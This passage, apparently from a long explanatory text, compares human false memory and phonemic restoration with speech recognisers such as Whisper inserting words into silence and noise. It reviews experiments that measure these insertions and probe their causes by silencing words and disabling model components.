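In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down each list immediately afterwards. They were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard, and on 40% of the lists they also wrote the missing word. Other words that weren't on the list appeared on only 14% of lists, so the students were not guessing freely. When students wrote the missing word, it was among the first fifth of their words in 2% of cases and among the last fifth in 63%. They may have turned to it as their memory of the real words ran out, although writing down the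 related words may also have brought it to mind.

The students then took a recognition test. They accepted 86% of the words they had heard, 84% of the missing words and only 2% of unrelated words. In 58% of cases, they were sure they had heard the missing word. A second experiment used 15-word lists and 30 new students, who wrote down the missing word for 55% of the lists they recalled. They recalled real words from the middle of a list slightly less often (47%), though the difference could be chance.

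These percentages say little about how often people misremember things in general, because Roediger and McDermott deliberately started from the lists that had worked best for Deese. Other lists produce no such errors. Deese's list for "butterfly" did not lead a single person to recall the missing word. What distinguishes the effective lists is that their words tend to make people think of the missing one. Deese measured this tendency in a separate group of people, and it had a correlation of 0.87 with false recall. The rate therefore rises with the strength of the expectation that the list creates. (Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, found a similar confusion in software that represents words by their meaning.)

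Roediger and McDermott suggest that a list of words works like a schema because the words share a theme and the missing word is the theme's best example, although a list isn't a schema in the sense that a restaurant visit is. Their results also bear on the objection that people add things because nobody told them to be careful. These students had been told to write only words they were reasonably confident about, and they had to remember a list for seconds rather than months. In informal demonstrations, even graduate students who knew the purpose of the lists remembered the missing word. Telling people to be accurate clearly helps with stories, but it doesn't eliminate additions.

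### Why additions feel like memories

In the second experiment, participants also marked each word they recognised as "remember" or "know". They chose "remember" if they could mentally relive hearing the word, for instance because they recalled the speaker's voice or the word before it, and "know" if they were sure it had been on the list but could not relive hearing it. For lists they had already written down once, participants marked 72% of falsely recognised missing words "remember", the same proportion as for real words. For lists they had not written down, the figures were 53% for missing words and 63% for real ones. Roediger and McDermott had expected false recognitions to be mostly of the "know" kind, as in earlier research.

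One explanation is a failure of source monitoring, the process of judging whether a remembered item was perceived, inferred or imagined. According to this account, which Marcia Johnson and colleagues developed, memories do not come with a label that gives their origin. People infer the origin from a memory's qualities. Memories of real events usually contain more detail about sights, sounds and places than memories of things someone only thought about. With the list for "sleep", the process could go wrong as follows:

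1. Hearing "bed", "rest" and "tired" brings "sleep" to mind, perhaps without the listener noticing.
2. At the test, "sleep" comes to mind easily because the listener thought of it recently.
3. The listener can readily imagine the word in the speaker's voice.
4. A word that comes easily and with a sound attached seems like one from the list, so the listener reports hearing it.

The effect of the earlier recall test supports this explanation. Writing down a list raised later false recognition of its missing word from 72% to 81%, and also raised the proportion of "remember" answers. A person who wrote "sleep" remembers writing it, and may confuse that with a memory of hearing it. Participants had explicit instructions to judge only whether they remembered the word from the tape.

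Bower and colleagues proposed something similar for stories. In the model they preferred, reading about a visit to the doctor leaves a record of the sentences and activates the general script, including the steps that the story omits. As the record fades, the reader relies more on how active each step is, but cannot tell from this whether the step was in this story, in a related one or only in the script. This would explain why a story about a dentist makes people more likely to misremember one about a doctor.

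Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory instead holds that people store two records of an experience in parallel. The verbatim trace preserves the exact words and how they sounded, and the gist trace preserves the meaning. The gist of the list is something like "words about sleeping", and "sleep" matches it better than most of the words on the list. A very strong match can feel like a recollection. People who still have the verbatim trace can avoid this error by recalling what the list contained, but verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces.

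The theory predicts that false memories outlast true ones, and they often do. In a review of this research, Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that correct recall of list words declines over time, while recall of the missing word stays high or increases. On delayed tests, people tend to recall the missing word more often than the words they heard. Source monitoring could also explain this, since people may forget where a word came from sooner than they forget the word. Deese's correlation fits the idea that a word comes to mind and people then mistake it for one they heard, but lists that bring a word to mind usually share its meaning too. The two theories may well describe different parts of the same process.

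Either way, a person's confidence is a poor test of whether something happened, and the fourth prediction is that the same holds for recognisers.

### How strongly expectation pulls on memory

Source monitoring and fuzzy-trace theory don't say how large an error should be. For simple quantities such as size, a model by Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues (1991) does. It applies Bayes' rule to memory, much as the previous section applied it to speech recognition. If both the sizes in a category and the errors in memory follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

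estimate = w × memory trace + (1 − w) × category average

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The memory trace is the size that a person would report from memory alone. The prior variance measures how much sizes differ within the category, and the noise variance measures how unreliable the trace is. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, or SD.) The weight w is close to 1 when memory is precise and close to 0 when memory is very noisy.

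Suppose objects of some kind average 10 cm with an SD of 2 cm, and someone's memory trace of one of them is 14 cm. If the noise also has an SD of 2 cm, w is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5 and the estimate is 12 cm. If the noise SD is 4 cm, w falls to 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8 cm, so most of the estimate comes from the category average. The person would still report it as the size of that particular object.

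*A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory* (Hemmer and Steyvers, 2009) extends the formula to a person who draws several independent samples from memory. The noise variance is then divided by the number of samples, so with four samples and a noise SD of 4 cm, it drops from 16 to 4. If those samples average 14 cm, the estimate is again 12 cm.

Using the category makes people more accurate overall but less accurate for unusual objects. With a noise SD of 4 cm, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 4 cm for someone who relies on the trace alone and about 1.8 cm for someone who uses the formula. But for an object that measures 16 cm, the formula gives 11.2 cm on average, which is 4.8 cm too small.

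Hemmer and Steyvers tested these ideas with pictures of fruit and vegetables. Eighteen students first set each picture to the smallest, average and largest size the object might be. Another 25 students then saw pictures within those ranges for 2 seconds each and later used a slider to reproduce the sizes. They tended to make small items too large and large items too small. Knowledge of the particular object also had an effect. The students remembered an apple that was small for an apple as relatively bigger, and a large one as relatively smaller. Abstract shapes showed only the general pull towards the middle, since they have no usual size.

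Critics doubt that people in such experiments learn and use an average. Duffy and Smith (2017) re-examined Huttenlocher's work in *On the Category Adjustment Model* and found a pull towards recently seen items instead. When sizes vary at random, the last few items are usually nearer the middle than an extreme one, so a pull towards recent items looks much like a pull towards the average. The fruit and vegetable results are better evidence for the role of prior knowledge, because a pull towards recent pictures would not depend on whether the object was an apple or an unfamiliar shape. However, Hemmer and Steyvers aimed to match only the general pattern, not the exact size of the errors.

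The formula describes a shift along a scale, but someone who remembers books in an office that had none has made an error about a yes-or-no question. The calculation for "known allergies" is a better model for such questions. If a faint memory of the room fits "books" and "no books" about equally well, the answer depends almost entirely on how common books are in offices.

### Hearing sounds that are missing

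In the memory experiments, people usually perceived the material correctly and added to it later. Richard Warren showed in *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds* (1970) that listeners can fill a gap almost as soon as they hear it. He recorded the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city" and replaced the first "s" of "legislatures", and parts of the neighbouring sounds, with a cough. He asked 20 people whether any speech sound was missing. Nineteen said no, and the other named the wrong sound. Nobody could say exactly where the cough had occurred. Researchers call this effect phonemic restoration, after the phoneme, the basic unit of speech sound.

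A tone in place of the cough had the same effect, but when Warren left the gap silent, listeners easily noticed it and knew where it was. An ideal Bayesian listener would do the same, since a loud cough could have covered an "s" but silence could not. Whisper's insertions over silence differ from the human illusion in this respect, because there was no noise that could have hidden speech.

Warren's listeners may not all have heard an "s". Some may have noticed something odd but still said the word was complete because they knew what it should be. Arthur Samuel separated the two possibilities in *Phonemic Restoration* (1981). He made two versions of each word, one with noise replacing a speech sound and the other with noise added over the intact sound. Listeners who hear the missing sound should be unable to tell the versions apart, while those who are only inclined to say "intact" will say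 it more often for both versions but can still distinguish them to some extent.

Samuel found that people were worse at telling the two versions apart in real words than in invented ones, and worse still if they had just encountered the word. Knowledge of words therefore seems to change what people hear. The rest of the sentence, by contrast, made listeners more willing to call a word intact but didn't make the two versions sound more alike. Restoration also worked better when the noise resembled the missing speech sound, so it depends on having some compatible sound as well as on expectation.

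Restoration usually gives listeners the right word, but Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician, has studied cases in which a suggestion may lead them to hear the wrong one. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (2011), Fraser, Stevenson and Marks used a recording from a New Zealand murder case, a 1994 call in which a man told the emergency services that his family was dead. More than a decade later, a detective listening to the call thought that an indistinct stretch contained the words "I shot the prick". The defence disputed that these were words at all. The courts kept the alleged confession from the jury at the man's retrial, and he was acquitted.

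Fraser and colleagues played the call to people who did not know about the dispute and asked what they heard. They then suggested the detective's version and played the recording again. Listeners did not hear the confession on their own, but many heard it after the suggestion. Some still heard it even after learning of reasons to doubt it. The recording was the same every time, so the change must have come from the suggestion, an effect psychologists call priming.

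Some of those listeners may not have heard the words but only agreed that they were possible, a distinction Samuel's method was designed to test. This makes little difference to a court, because a juror who accepts a false confession does the same damage either way. Fraser has argued for years against giving juries a police transcript of an unclear recording and telling them to trust their own ears, because by then they have already read what they are supposed to hear.

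Priming also affects the most obvious way to check a machine's transcript, which is to read it while playing the recording. A reader will probably notice a sentence that nobody said if the speech is clear, but when there is mumbling or background noise, reading the inserted words may make the reader hear them. It is safer to listen to the doubtful passage and write down what is audible before looking at the transcript.

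## Experiments on speech models given silence and noise

The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so every word a recogniser produces is inserted content, and researchers can count insertions in thousands of clips without listening to them. The count is accurate only if the clips contain no speech, and researchers mostly rely on the imperfect labels of public sound collections to establish that. UrbanSound8K, a popular collection of 8,732 city sounds, includes children playing and street music, so some of its clips may contain real words.

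### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Barański and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, using Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips. Most came from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second extracts from YouTube videos. They excluded everything tagged as speech, human voices or singing, and also all music, because the tags did not reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces. They added clips of silence and artificial noise. They set Whisper's language to English and allowed no randomness in its choice of tokens. Whisper wrote letters or numbers for 121,378 clips (40.3%).

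"Thank you" made up 24.76% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" 10.32%. The ten most common outputs, which also included "so", "you" and "oh my god", accounted for half the total. Less often, for roughly 560 clips, Whisper wrote "subtitles by the amara org community", which refers to a website where volunteers subtitle videos. Almost 40,000 outputs, a third of the total, occurred only once. Whisper therefore repeats a few phrases often, but it also writes many that nobody could list in advance.

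The type of sound made little difference to how often Whisper wrote something. Among 8,272 ten-second clips, the rate ranged from 31.4% for background sounds to 48.9% for sounds without a clear source. But the type of sound sometimes affected what Whisper wrote. Animal noises led to looping about twice as often as most other sounds, often with words such as "woof". Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that a barking dog became "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn became "the train is coming up". It is harder to explain why a rooster became "i'm the best".

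### Short clips, long clips and stock phrases

Clip length had a much larger effect. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of their clips to make clips of fixed lengths. The last two columns below come from multiplying their figures.

| Clip length | Clips with text | Share of this text among the 30 commonest outputs | Clips with a common output | Clips with other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
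| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% | 44% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% | 5% | 6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% | 13% | 14% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% | 53% | 10% |

The rate was high for very short clips, fell as clips got longer, and then rose again. Nearly all of this U-shape came from the stock phrases, while the rate for other text stayed between 6% and 14%. When a shortened or lengthened clip produced text, that text matched the original clip's text in fewer than a third of cases, so the sound itself did not determine the words.

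The exact figures are uncertain. About 41% of the clips in the comparison of sound types produced text, compared with 11.6% here, although both sets of clips were ten seconds long. The reason for this gap is unclear. The 200 clips may not have been typical, since 70.5% of them produced text in their original form, which is unusually high.

### Adding silence or noise to speech

Barański and colleagues next took 80 recordings of read sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added noise before the speech, after it, or both. They counted loops and any phrase on a list of common insertions, which left out everyday phrases such as "thank you" that a speaker might really have said. One second of added noise caused a detected insertion in 0.3% of files, 10 seconds in 11.9%, 20 seconds in 27.8% and 30 seconds in 44.5%. Playing noise over the speech as well made little difference, and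 the rate for the longest additions was 46.1%. The insertions therefore came mainly from the stretches without speech, and much less from noise masking the words.

The overall rate was similar with silence in place of noise, at 17.1% compared with 21.1%, but the kind of insertion was quite different. Looping occurred in 80.3% of the detected cases after noise and 34.1% after silence, while listed phrases occurred in 21.6% after noise and 67.5% after silence. Listed phrases therefore appeared in about 11.5% of all files with added silence and 4.6% of all files with added noise.

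This comparison helps show whether the stock phrases come from a high prior or from stray subtitles. A high prior alone should make "thanks for watching" at least as common after noise as after silence. A higher rate after silence suggests that Whisper has learned to associate silence with these phrases, as it would from stray subtitles.

### One model, rates from 21% to 100%

In September 2026 Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala published hallucination rates for three sizes of Whisper on three collections of audio. Two of these were ESC-50, which contains environmental sounds, and FSD50K, a large collection of labelled sounds from which they had removed speech, voices and music.

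| Whisper model | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K | FSD50K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23.50% | 12.33% | 21.35% |
| Medium | 26.50% | 14.52% | 41.95% |
| Large-v3 | 44.25% | 76.08% | 21.35% |

The largest model was by far the worst on city sounds, but on FSD50K the medium model was worst and the other two tied. Size also had no consistent effect in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), where large-v3 had a higher hallucination rate than small on UrbanSound8K (96% and 67%) but a lower one on FSD50K (75% and 82%).

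Their figures are also much higher than those in the table, mainly because they counted differently. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded the text whenever the no-speech probability exceeded 0.6. Aparin and colleagues followed Whisper's usual rule, which discards text only if the decoder's average token probability is also low. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output at all and got 99.97% for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K. The most common output also varies with the sounds and the software settings. More than half of the clips in *Calm-Whisper* produced the single word "so", which made up only 3.8% of the outputs in the experiment by Barański and colleagues.

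The measured rate also depends on whether punctuation counts as inserted content. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested large-v3 on 42 clips of faint room noise and found words in 61.9% of the transcripts. The rate is 100% if a lone full stop also counts. On 1,168 FSD50K clips without voices, the two figures were 89.9% and 100%, whereas Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's rule gave 21.35% on their selection from the same collection. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same counting rule and similar clips.

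### Recognisers other than Whisper

In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen speech recognisers on the same 630 clips of silence, room noise, other noises and instrumental music. They counted a recogniser as producing text for a clip if its transcript still contained at least one letter after they removed labels such as "[music]". The table gives some of their results.

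| Recogniser | Design | Silent clips with text | All clips with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | Encoder-decoder | 100% | 99.7% |
| Whisper medium | Encoder-decoder | 0% | 86.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 25% | 77.0% |
| Canary-1B | Encoder-decoder | 100% | 77.5% |
| OWSM v3.1 | Encoder-decoder | 78% | 92.7% |
| HuBERT-large | CTC | 0% | 61.4% |
| Conformer-CTC | CTC | 0% | 11.1% |
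| Conformer-RNN-T | Transducer | 0% | 1.9% |

None of the seven CTC and transducer models produced any text from silence. From noise, they usually produced short fragments, not sentences. This supports the third prediction, that models which give more weight to text context insert more unspoken text. HuBERT-large, a CTC model, still produced text from noise very often, though a stray letter or two is less likely to mislead a reader than a fluent sentence.

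The decoder's size seems to matter less than its design. Whisper turbo has four decoder layers and large-v3 has 32, but turbo produced text for 74.3% of the clips, only slightly fewer than large-v3.

Speech language models have an even larger text component, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on 1,000 noisy clips chosen to provoke false transcripts. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, Fun-ASR for 29.3% and a version of Qwen2-Audio with extra training for 35.5%. Because some clips contained very faint speech and the paper gives no rate for Whisper, these results don't show whether the models do better or worse than Whisper.

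Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, inserted silence at a random point in recorded sentences, lasting 25%, 50% or 75% as long as the sentence. The word error rates of Whisper and of Granite, a speech language model, rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. Those of Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, also speech language models, barely changed. A large language model in the decoder therefore doesn't necessarily make a recogniser more prone to errors around silence, although word error rate doesn't separate insertions from other mistakes.

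Models that answer questions about audio also report speech that isn't there, including phrases that Whisper, a dedicated speech recogniser, often inserts. The benchmark *MECAT* (2025) includes two clips without discernible speech. For one of them, MiMo-Audio reported a male voice saying "Thank you", and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported "I'm gonna be a daddy". For the other, both tested sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni reported the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni-Flash correctly reported no speech in either clip. Two clips are far too few to rank the models.

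### Why "thanks for watching"?

Barański and colleagues attribute the stock phrases largely to Whisper's training on video transcripts. To train Whisper, Radford and colleagues cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript that fell within it. They found that many transcripts were incomplete or poorly aligned with the sound. They removed the bad sources they identified, but some such errors probably remained. They also kept only a sample of the segments without speech, which left fewer examples where the correct output was no text.

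It is reasonable to expect "Thanks for watching" at the end of a web video, where a caption may show it over the closing music, but not in a recording of a jackhammer.

The subtitle credits are the best evidence for this explanation. Whisper could have learned "thank you" and "thanks for watching" from ordinary speech. But hardly anyone says "subtitles by the Amara.org community" aloud, so Whisper almost certainly learned this line from written captions, which would typically display it when nobody was talking. The same pattern appears in other languages. Zolkepli mentions a Russian phrase meaning "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

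Stray captions can't explain all of these outputs. A third of the outputs in the largest experiment appeared only once, and few of the examples above sound like captions from the end of a video. Canary-1B also produced text for every silent clip, although its developers trained it without web-scale data. Captions may therefore explain which phrases Whisper tends to produce better than they explain why recognisers produce text when no one is speaking.

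Whisper's 30-second window is another possible cause. Barański and colleagues found that insertions became much more common once speech and added noise together exceeded 30 seconds. They suspect this is due to the extra rules Whisper applies when a recording needs more than one window. But clips of noise lasting exactly 30 seconds, which fit into one window, had an insertion rate of 62.3%, and the rate for one-second clips was not much lower.

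The stock phrases peak with one-second and 30-second clips, which suggests a different link with the 30-second window. A one-second clip is followed by 29 seconds of padding, so the input is close to pure silence, while a 30-second clip fills the window with noise. Both may resemble the badly captioned segments in the training data more closely than a mixture of noise and padding does. That would explain the peaks, but it is only a guess.

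A third possible explanation is that Whisper's default decoding settings prevent it from choosing the end-of-transcript token first. Borodin and colleagues removed this rule, and the rate of invented text did not change. The end-of-transcript token tended to score higher for clips without speech than for clips with speech, but another token usually scored higher still.

When Barański and colleagues had Whisper search more thoroughly for the most probable transcript, by keeping five candidates instead of one, the proportion of files with a listed phrase rose from about 5% to 15%. These phrases are therefore not just a result of choosing one token at a time, since Whisper assigns them a higher probability than the alternatives.

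Decoding affects how much of this text a user sees. With Whisper medium, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found an average rate of 13% when they discarded text at a no-speech probability above 0.4, and 43% when they raised the threshold to 0.7. Zolkepli still attributes the text to what the model has learned, and his comparison of two related models supports him. Whisper turbo wrote words for 80.7% of the FSD50K clips. A Malay version, further trained on data that included non-speech audio, did so for 9.3% with the same decoding procedure, though it also missed a lot of real speech. Together, the results suggest that training is the main cause, but the role of the window remains uncertain.

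### From empty clips to conversations

These experiments provide little evidence about insertions within ordinary speech, such as the recipe in the peanut-butter clip. The tests that added noise to speech counted only loops and phrases from a list, so they could not have detected such an insertion. Borodin and colleagues excluded insertions mixed with real speech because no automatic method can reliably identify them.

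The rates also differ between collections of audio. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and looked for long loops of repeated text, or for words where a voice activity detector found no speech. He found at least one of these in 54.70% of the AudioSet clips but only 0.41% of the GigaSpeech clips. Both collections draw on YouTube, and GigaSpeech also includes podcasts, but GigaSpeech's creators had cut its recordings to the parts where people speak.

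## Experiments that remove a word's sound or disable parts of a speech model

Researchers have silenced single words in a recording and left the rest intact, or switched off parts of a model to see which errors disappear. These experiments test how much a recogniser relies on expectation while somebody is talking, whereas clips without speech show only what it writes when there is nothing to transcribe. Both kinds of experiment give better evidence about causes than error counts do, although several lack the controls needed to be conclusive.

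### Silencing one word

Sailor and colleagues measured how far a word in a transcript depends on its own stretch of sound. They took sentences from TED talks, meetings and audiobooks, used alignment software to find where a word or short phrase began and ended, and replaced that stretch with silence. They then calculated what they call the Acoustic Evidence Contribution:

contribution = log P(word | earlier words, original audio) − log P(word | earlier words, edited audio)

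Both probabilities are for the word the speaker said. In both cases the model receives the correct earlier words, so only the sound differs. When a word has several tokens, the contribution is the average over those tokens.

Sailor and colleagues call a contribution high if it exceeds log 2, meaning the original sound makes the word more than twice as probable. If silencing a word cuts its probability from 90% to 30%, the ratio is 3 and the contribution is high. If it falls only to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the contribution is low. The threshold seems reasonable, because 69.8% of the silenced words and phrases exceeded it, compared with 1.33% of untouched words at least two words away.

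The test covered six systems and 8,927 words and phrases. The table gives the share of correctly transcribed single words with a low contribution, averaged over the three collections.

| System | Parameters (billions) | Correct words with a low contribution | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 8.3 | 33.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.7 | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Whisper v3 | 1.5 | 36.4% | 9.8% |
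| Voxtral Small | 24.3 | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 2.3 | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| MERaLiON-3-ASR | 3.3 | 48.7% | 8.1% |

The share of words that depended little on their own sound had no evident link with word error rate, with a rank correlation of 0.03 across the 18 combinations of system and collection. Granite made the fewest errors but had the second-highest share. Size doesn't explain the differences either, since Voxtral has 16 times as many parameters as Whisper and almost the same share. This is some evidence against the third prediction, that models with a larger text component rely more on expectation, but a comparison of six systems that differ in many other ways can't rule it out.

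Sailor and colleagues then had the systems transcribe the edited recordings from scratch. They took the words and phrases that each system had originally got right and sorted them into fifths by contribution. The systems still wrote 76% to 83% of the silenced words and phrases in the lowest fifth, depending on the collection, but about 1% in the highest.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a one-token word a probability of 98%. If the word's contribution is low, silencing it leaves a probability of at least 49%, which hardly any other word can overtake. The second test also shows that the model usually still outputs the word when it has only its own transcript to rely on instead of the correct earlier words.

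A word that a model still transcribes after its sound has been removed is inserted content, because the edited recording no longer contains it. But this is a mild case, since the model adds a single predictable word that the speaker originally said, with real speech on both sides. In the peanut-butter clip, by contrast, the model invented a recipe after the speech had ended.

Sailor and colleagues warn that a low contribution doesn't prove that the model got the word from the text alone. The encoder processes the whole clip, so the model may also use the words that follow or traces of the missing word in the neighbouring sounds. They also point out that the measure covers only words somebody spoke, since an insertion in an ordinary transcript has no stretch of sound to remove.

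Replacing a word with silence rather than noise may also affect the results. Warren's listeners heard a missing speech sound as present when a cough replaced it, but noticed the gap when it was silent. A recogniser that treats silence as a sign that nobody spoke would lower a word's probability even if the context strongly favoured it, so it might output more of the removed words when noise replaces them. Sailor and colleagues also tried noise and music, and the measure picked out the edited words about equally well, but the figures above all come from silence.

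### Clues elsewhere in the recording

Lebryk and colleagues tried to separate the sources of information a model could use to write a number that had been silenced in a recording. They compared the number's probability when only the number was silenced with its probability when the whole clip was silenced. Any difference comes from the rest of the recording.

The drop for a generic voice, described earlier, was largest in Cohere's speech recogniser, Transcribe. The rest of a real VoxPopuli recording multiplied the number's probability by about 4.6 per character, but the rest of the same sentence in a generic synthetic voice multiplied it by only 1.7. Later words can't explain the drop, since both versions contained the same words. Whisper showed the opposite pattern, with factors of 2.0 for the real recordings and 2.7 for the generic voice, so it probably used the surrounding speech in a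 more ordinary way.

Adding unrelated speech to the end of a clip also changed what some models wrote earlier in the transcript. On the original VoxPopuli clips, Transcribe reproduced 30% of the mistakes in the reference transcripts that the audio contradicts. With eight seconds of conversation from another source at the end, it reproduced 6%. Extra speech from VoxPopuli made no difference. Lebryk and colleagues also tested the reverse by adding a VoxPopuli clip to the end of sentences that models had transcribed correctly, spoken in synthetic copies of new speakers' voices. Five models then switched to the reference mistake 4 to 10 percentage points more often than after a control clip.

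The sentence itself was the same each time, so the extra audio must have caused the change. (Granite was an exception, and the added conversation barely affected it.)

Spelling provides another test, since "anyone" and "any one" sound the same. LibriSpeech's reference transcripts contain both, and eight of the eleven models matched the spelling in the transcript more often than expected by chance. They can't have inferred the spelling from the sound of the word, but they might have inferred it from an old-fashioned style in the rest of the sentence, so this result is weaker evidence that they used a clue in the voice or the recording.

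### Expectations in the encoder

Lebryk and colleagues found that the encoder, as well as the decoder, can contribute to the insertion of expected words. In one example, the speaker says "we should return to Geneva format", but the reference transcript adds "the" before "Geneva", and some models do the same. Lebryk and colleagues cut out the relevant stretch of audio, ran it through the encoder on its own, and replaced the original features with the resulting ones. This often removed the extra word, which means that the surrounding audio had already altered the encoder's features for that stretch.

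The same exchange was less effective for words that the reference wrongly leaves out. Speakers in the European Parliament often begin with "thank you, Mr President", which the VoxPopuli references systematically omit. Microsoft's speech language model Phi-4 never transcribed the phrase when given the full clip. When Lebryk and colleagues restricted its decoder to the features for those opening words, the phrase appeared in 89% of cases. It also appeared in 61% of cases when they asked for a Spanish translation of the full clip. The information was therefore available to the model, but it didn't use it when transcribing.

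This result concerns omissions, but it is also relevant to insertions. A model may make an error because the evidence was missing or because it didn't use clear evidence, and the transcript doesn't show which happened.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, used a different method to find expectations in the encoder. They made 700 synthetic sentences, each containing an unlikely word that sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Glazer and colleagues then disrupted one component of the network at a time, either replacing its activity with the activity produced by white noise or mixing the two.

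Disrupting the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of Whisper's 153 errors, and disrupting the decoder did so in 126. If the encoder only described the sound, disrupting it should have made the transcription less faithful, so the result suggests that it also contributes an expectation about what the speaker is likely to say. But the network has dozens of components, so the experiment had many chances to correct each error. When two candidate words sound similar, some disruptions would probably switch the output to the right one by chance. A fairer comparison would also count how often the same disruptions change a correct "rice" to "lice".

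In another experiment, Glazer and colleagues gave Whisper's decoder an unfinished description of the sound by skipping the upper layers of the 32-layer encoder. With the output of the first 22 or so layers, the decoder mostly wrote nothing or only punctuation. With a few more layers, it sometimes began correctly and then continued with fluent, unrelated text. In one recording, the speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and goes on to describe a troubled day, but from layer 26, Whisper produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."

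Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the peanut-butter recipe. The decoder had enough information to start a sentence but not enough to finish it, and it completed the sentence plausibly. The recording was clear, and the information was missing because the model had been deliberately changed. The result therefore supports the first prediction without relying on silence or noise. The situation is artificial, though, because the decoder had never been trained to decode the output of an intermediate layer.

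In the same experiment, Qwen2-Audio produced stock phrases instead, including "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, in English, Spanish and Chinese. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the phrase comes from RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. The second prediction was that insertions without context would be typical of the training data. A memorised test sentence fits that prediction even better than "thanks for watching" does.

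### Attention to text

Attention modules let a model use information from other positions in its input, such as earlier words or stretches of audio. Each module contains several heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different positions. Feed-forward modules then process each position separately.

Yan and colleagues switched off attention and feed-forward modules in a small speech language model by setting their output to zero. The model combined Whisper's encoder with a language model of 135 million parameters and was trained on 100 hours of audiobooks. They measured how much the probability of each hallucinated word changed. Disabling attention changed these probabilities more than disabling feed-forward modules did.

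They concluded that attention contributes more to hallucination, but this is hard to infer from the test. In such a model, attention is the only way the sound or the earlier words can influence the next word. Disabling it should therefore disrupt correct words too, but the score covers only hallucinated ones. The score also uses the absolute size of the change, so a module that suppresses an invented word would count as much as one that promotes it.

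Yan and colleagues also compared the model's attention to text and audio. For ordinary words, text received more attention in the early layers and audio gained importance in the later ones. For hallucinated words, attention went overwhelmingly to text in every layer. This would be expected if the model were continuing its own sentence without using the recording. But it could equally be a consequence of the error, because there may be nothing useful in the audio to attend to once a speaker has stopped.

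Other studies suggest caution about inferring causes from attention. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) examined a model that describes sounds, such as a dog barking, and found that it attended to the audio about as much when it invented an event as when it described a real one, though it could attend to different parts of the recording. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that a hallucinating model often concentrates on the beginning of the audio. A model can evidently attend to the recording and still invent something if it attends to the wrong part.

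*Inherited Heads* (2026) studied models that answer questions about several speakers. It ranked their attention heads by how much attention each paid to the relevant stretch, and separately by how much of that attention moved when the question changed. In one model, the two top-100 lists shared only four heads. A head that attends strongly to something may do so regardless of the task.

### A redesigned model and a doubtful figure

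Yan and colleagues' redesigned model, AudioSLM, is a better test of whether access to the audio matters. They added a CTC module, whose output controls a gate that strengthens or weakens the audio features before the language model receives them. They also added cross-attention layers, which let the language model access the audio separately from the text, much as Whisper's decoder does.

On clear audiobook speech, the rate of all inserted words fell from 3.69% to 0.74%. It was 3.50% without the cross-attention layers, almost as high as in the original model, and 1.52% without the gate. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from the cross-attention layers, which give the language model a separate route to the sound. Substitutions rose slightly, from 4.78% to 5.20%.

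The paper's main result is that the "hallucination error rate" fell from 52.01% to 8.69%. Neither figure fits the paper's own definition, since all insertions together came to only 3.69% and 0.74%. The insertion figures look sound, because the substitutions, deletions and insertions add up to the word error rates the paper gives elsewhere.

The 52.01% may be the share of insertions that were hallucinations. Hallucinated words would then have fallen from about 1.9 to 0.06 per 100 spoken, which is even more impressive. But this reading weakens the finding that the hallucination figure rises with the size of the language model. The share could have risen simply because the larger models made fewer ordinary insertions, so even the direction of the effect is less certain than it looks.

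### Three heads in Whisper

Wang and colleagues tested whether the self-attention heads in Whisper's decoder, which draw on the text written so far, cause its insertions. They disabled the heads of Whisper large-v3 one head number at a time and ran the model on the city sounds in UrbanSound8K. Disabling head 1 had the largest effect, lowering the hallucination rate by more than 30 percentage points, followed by heads 6 and 11.

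| Disabled heads | City sounds with any output | Word error rate on clear audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% |
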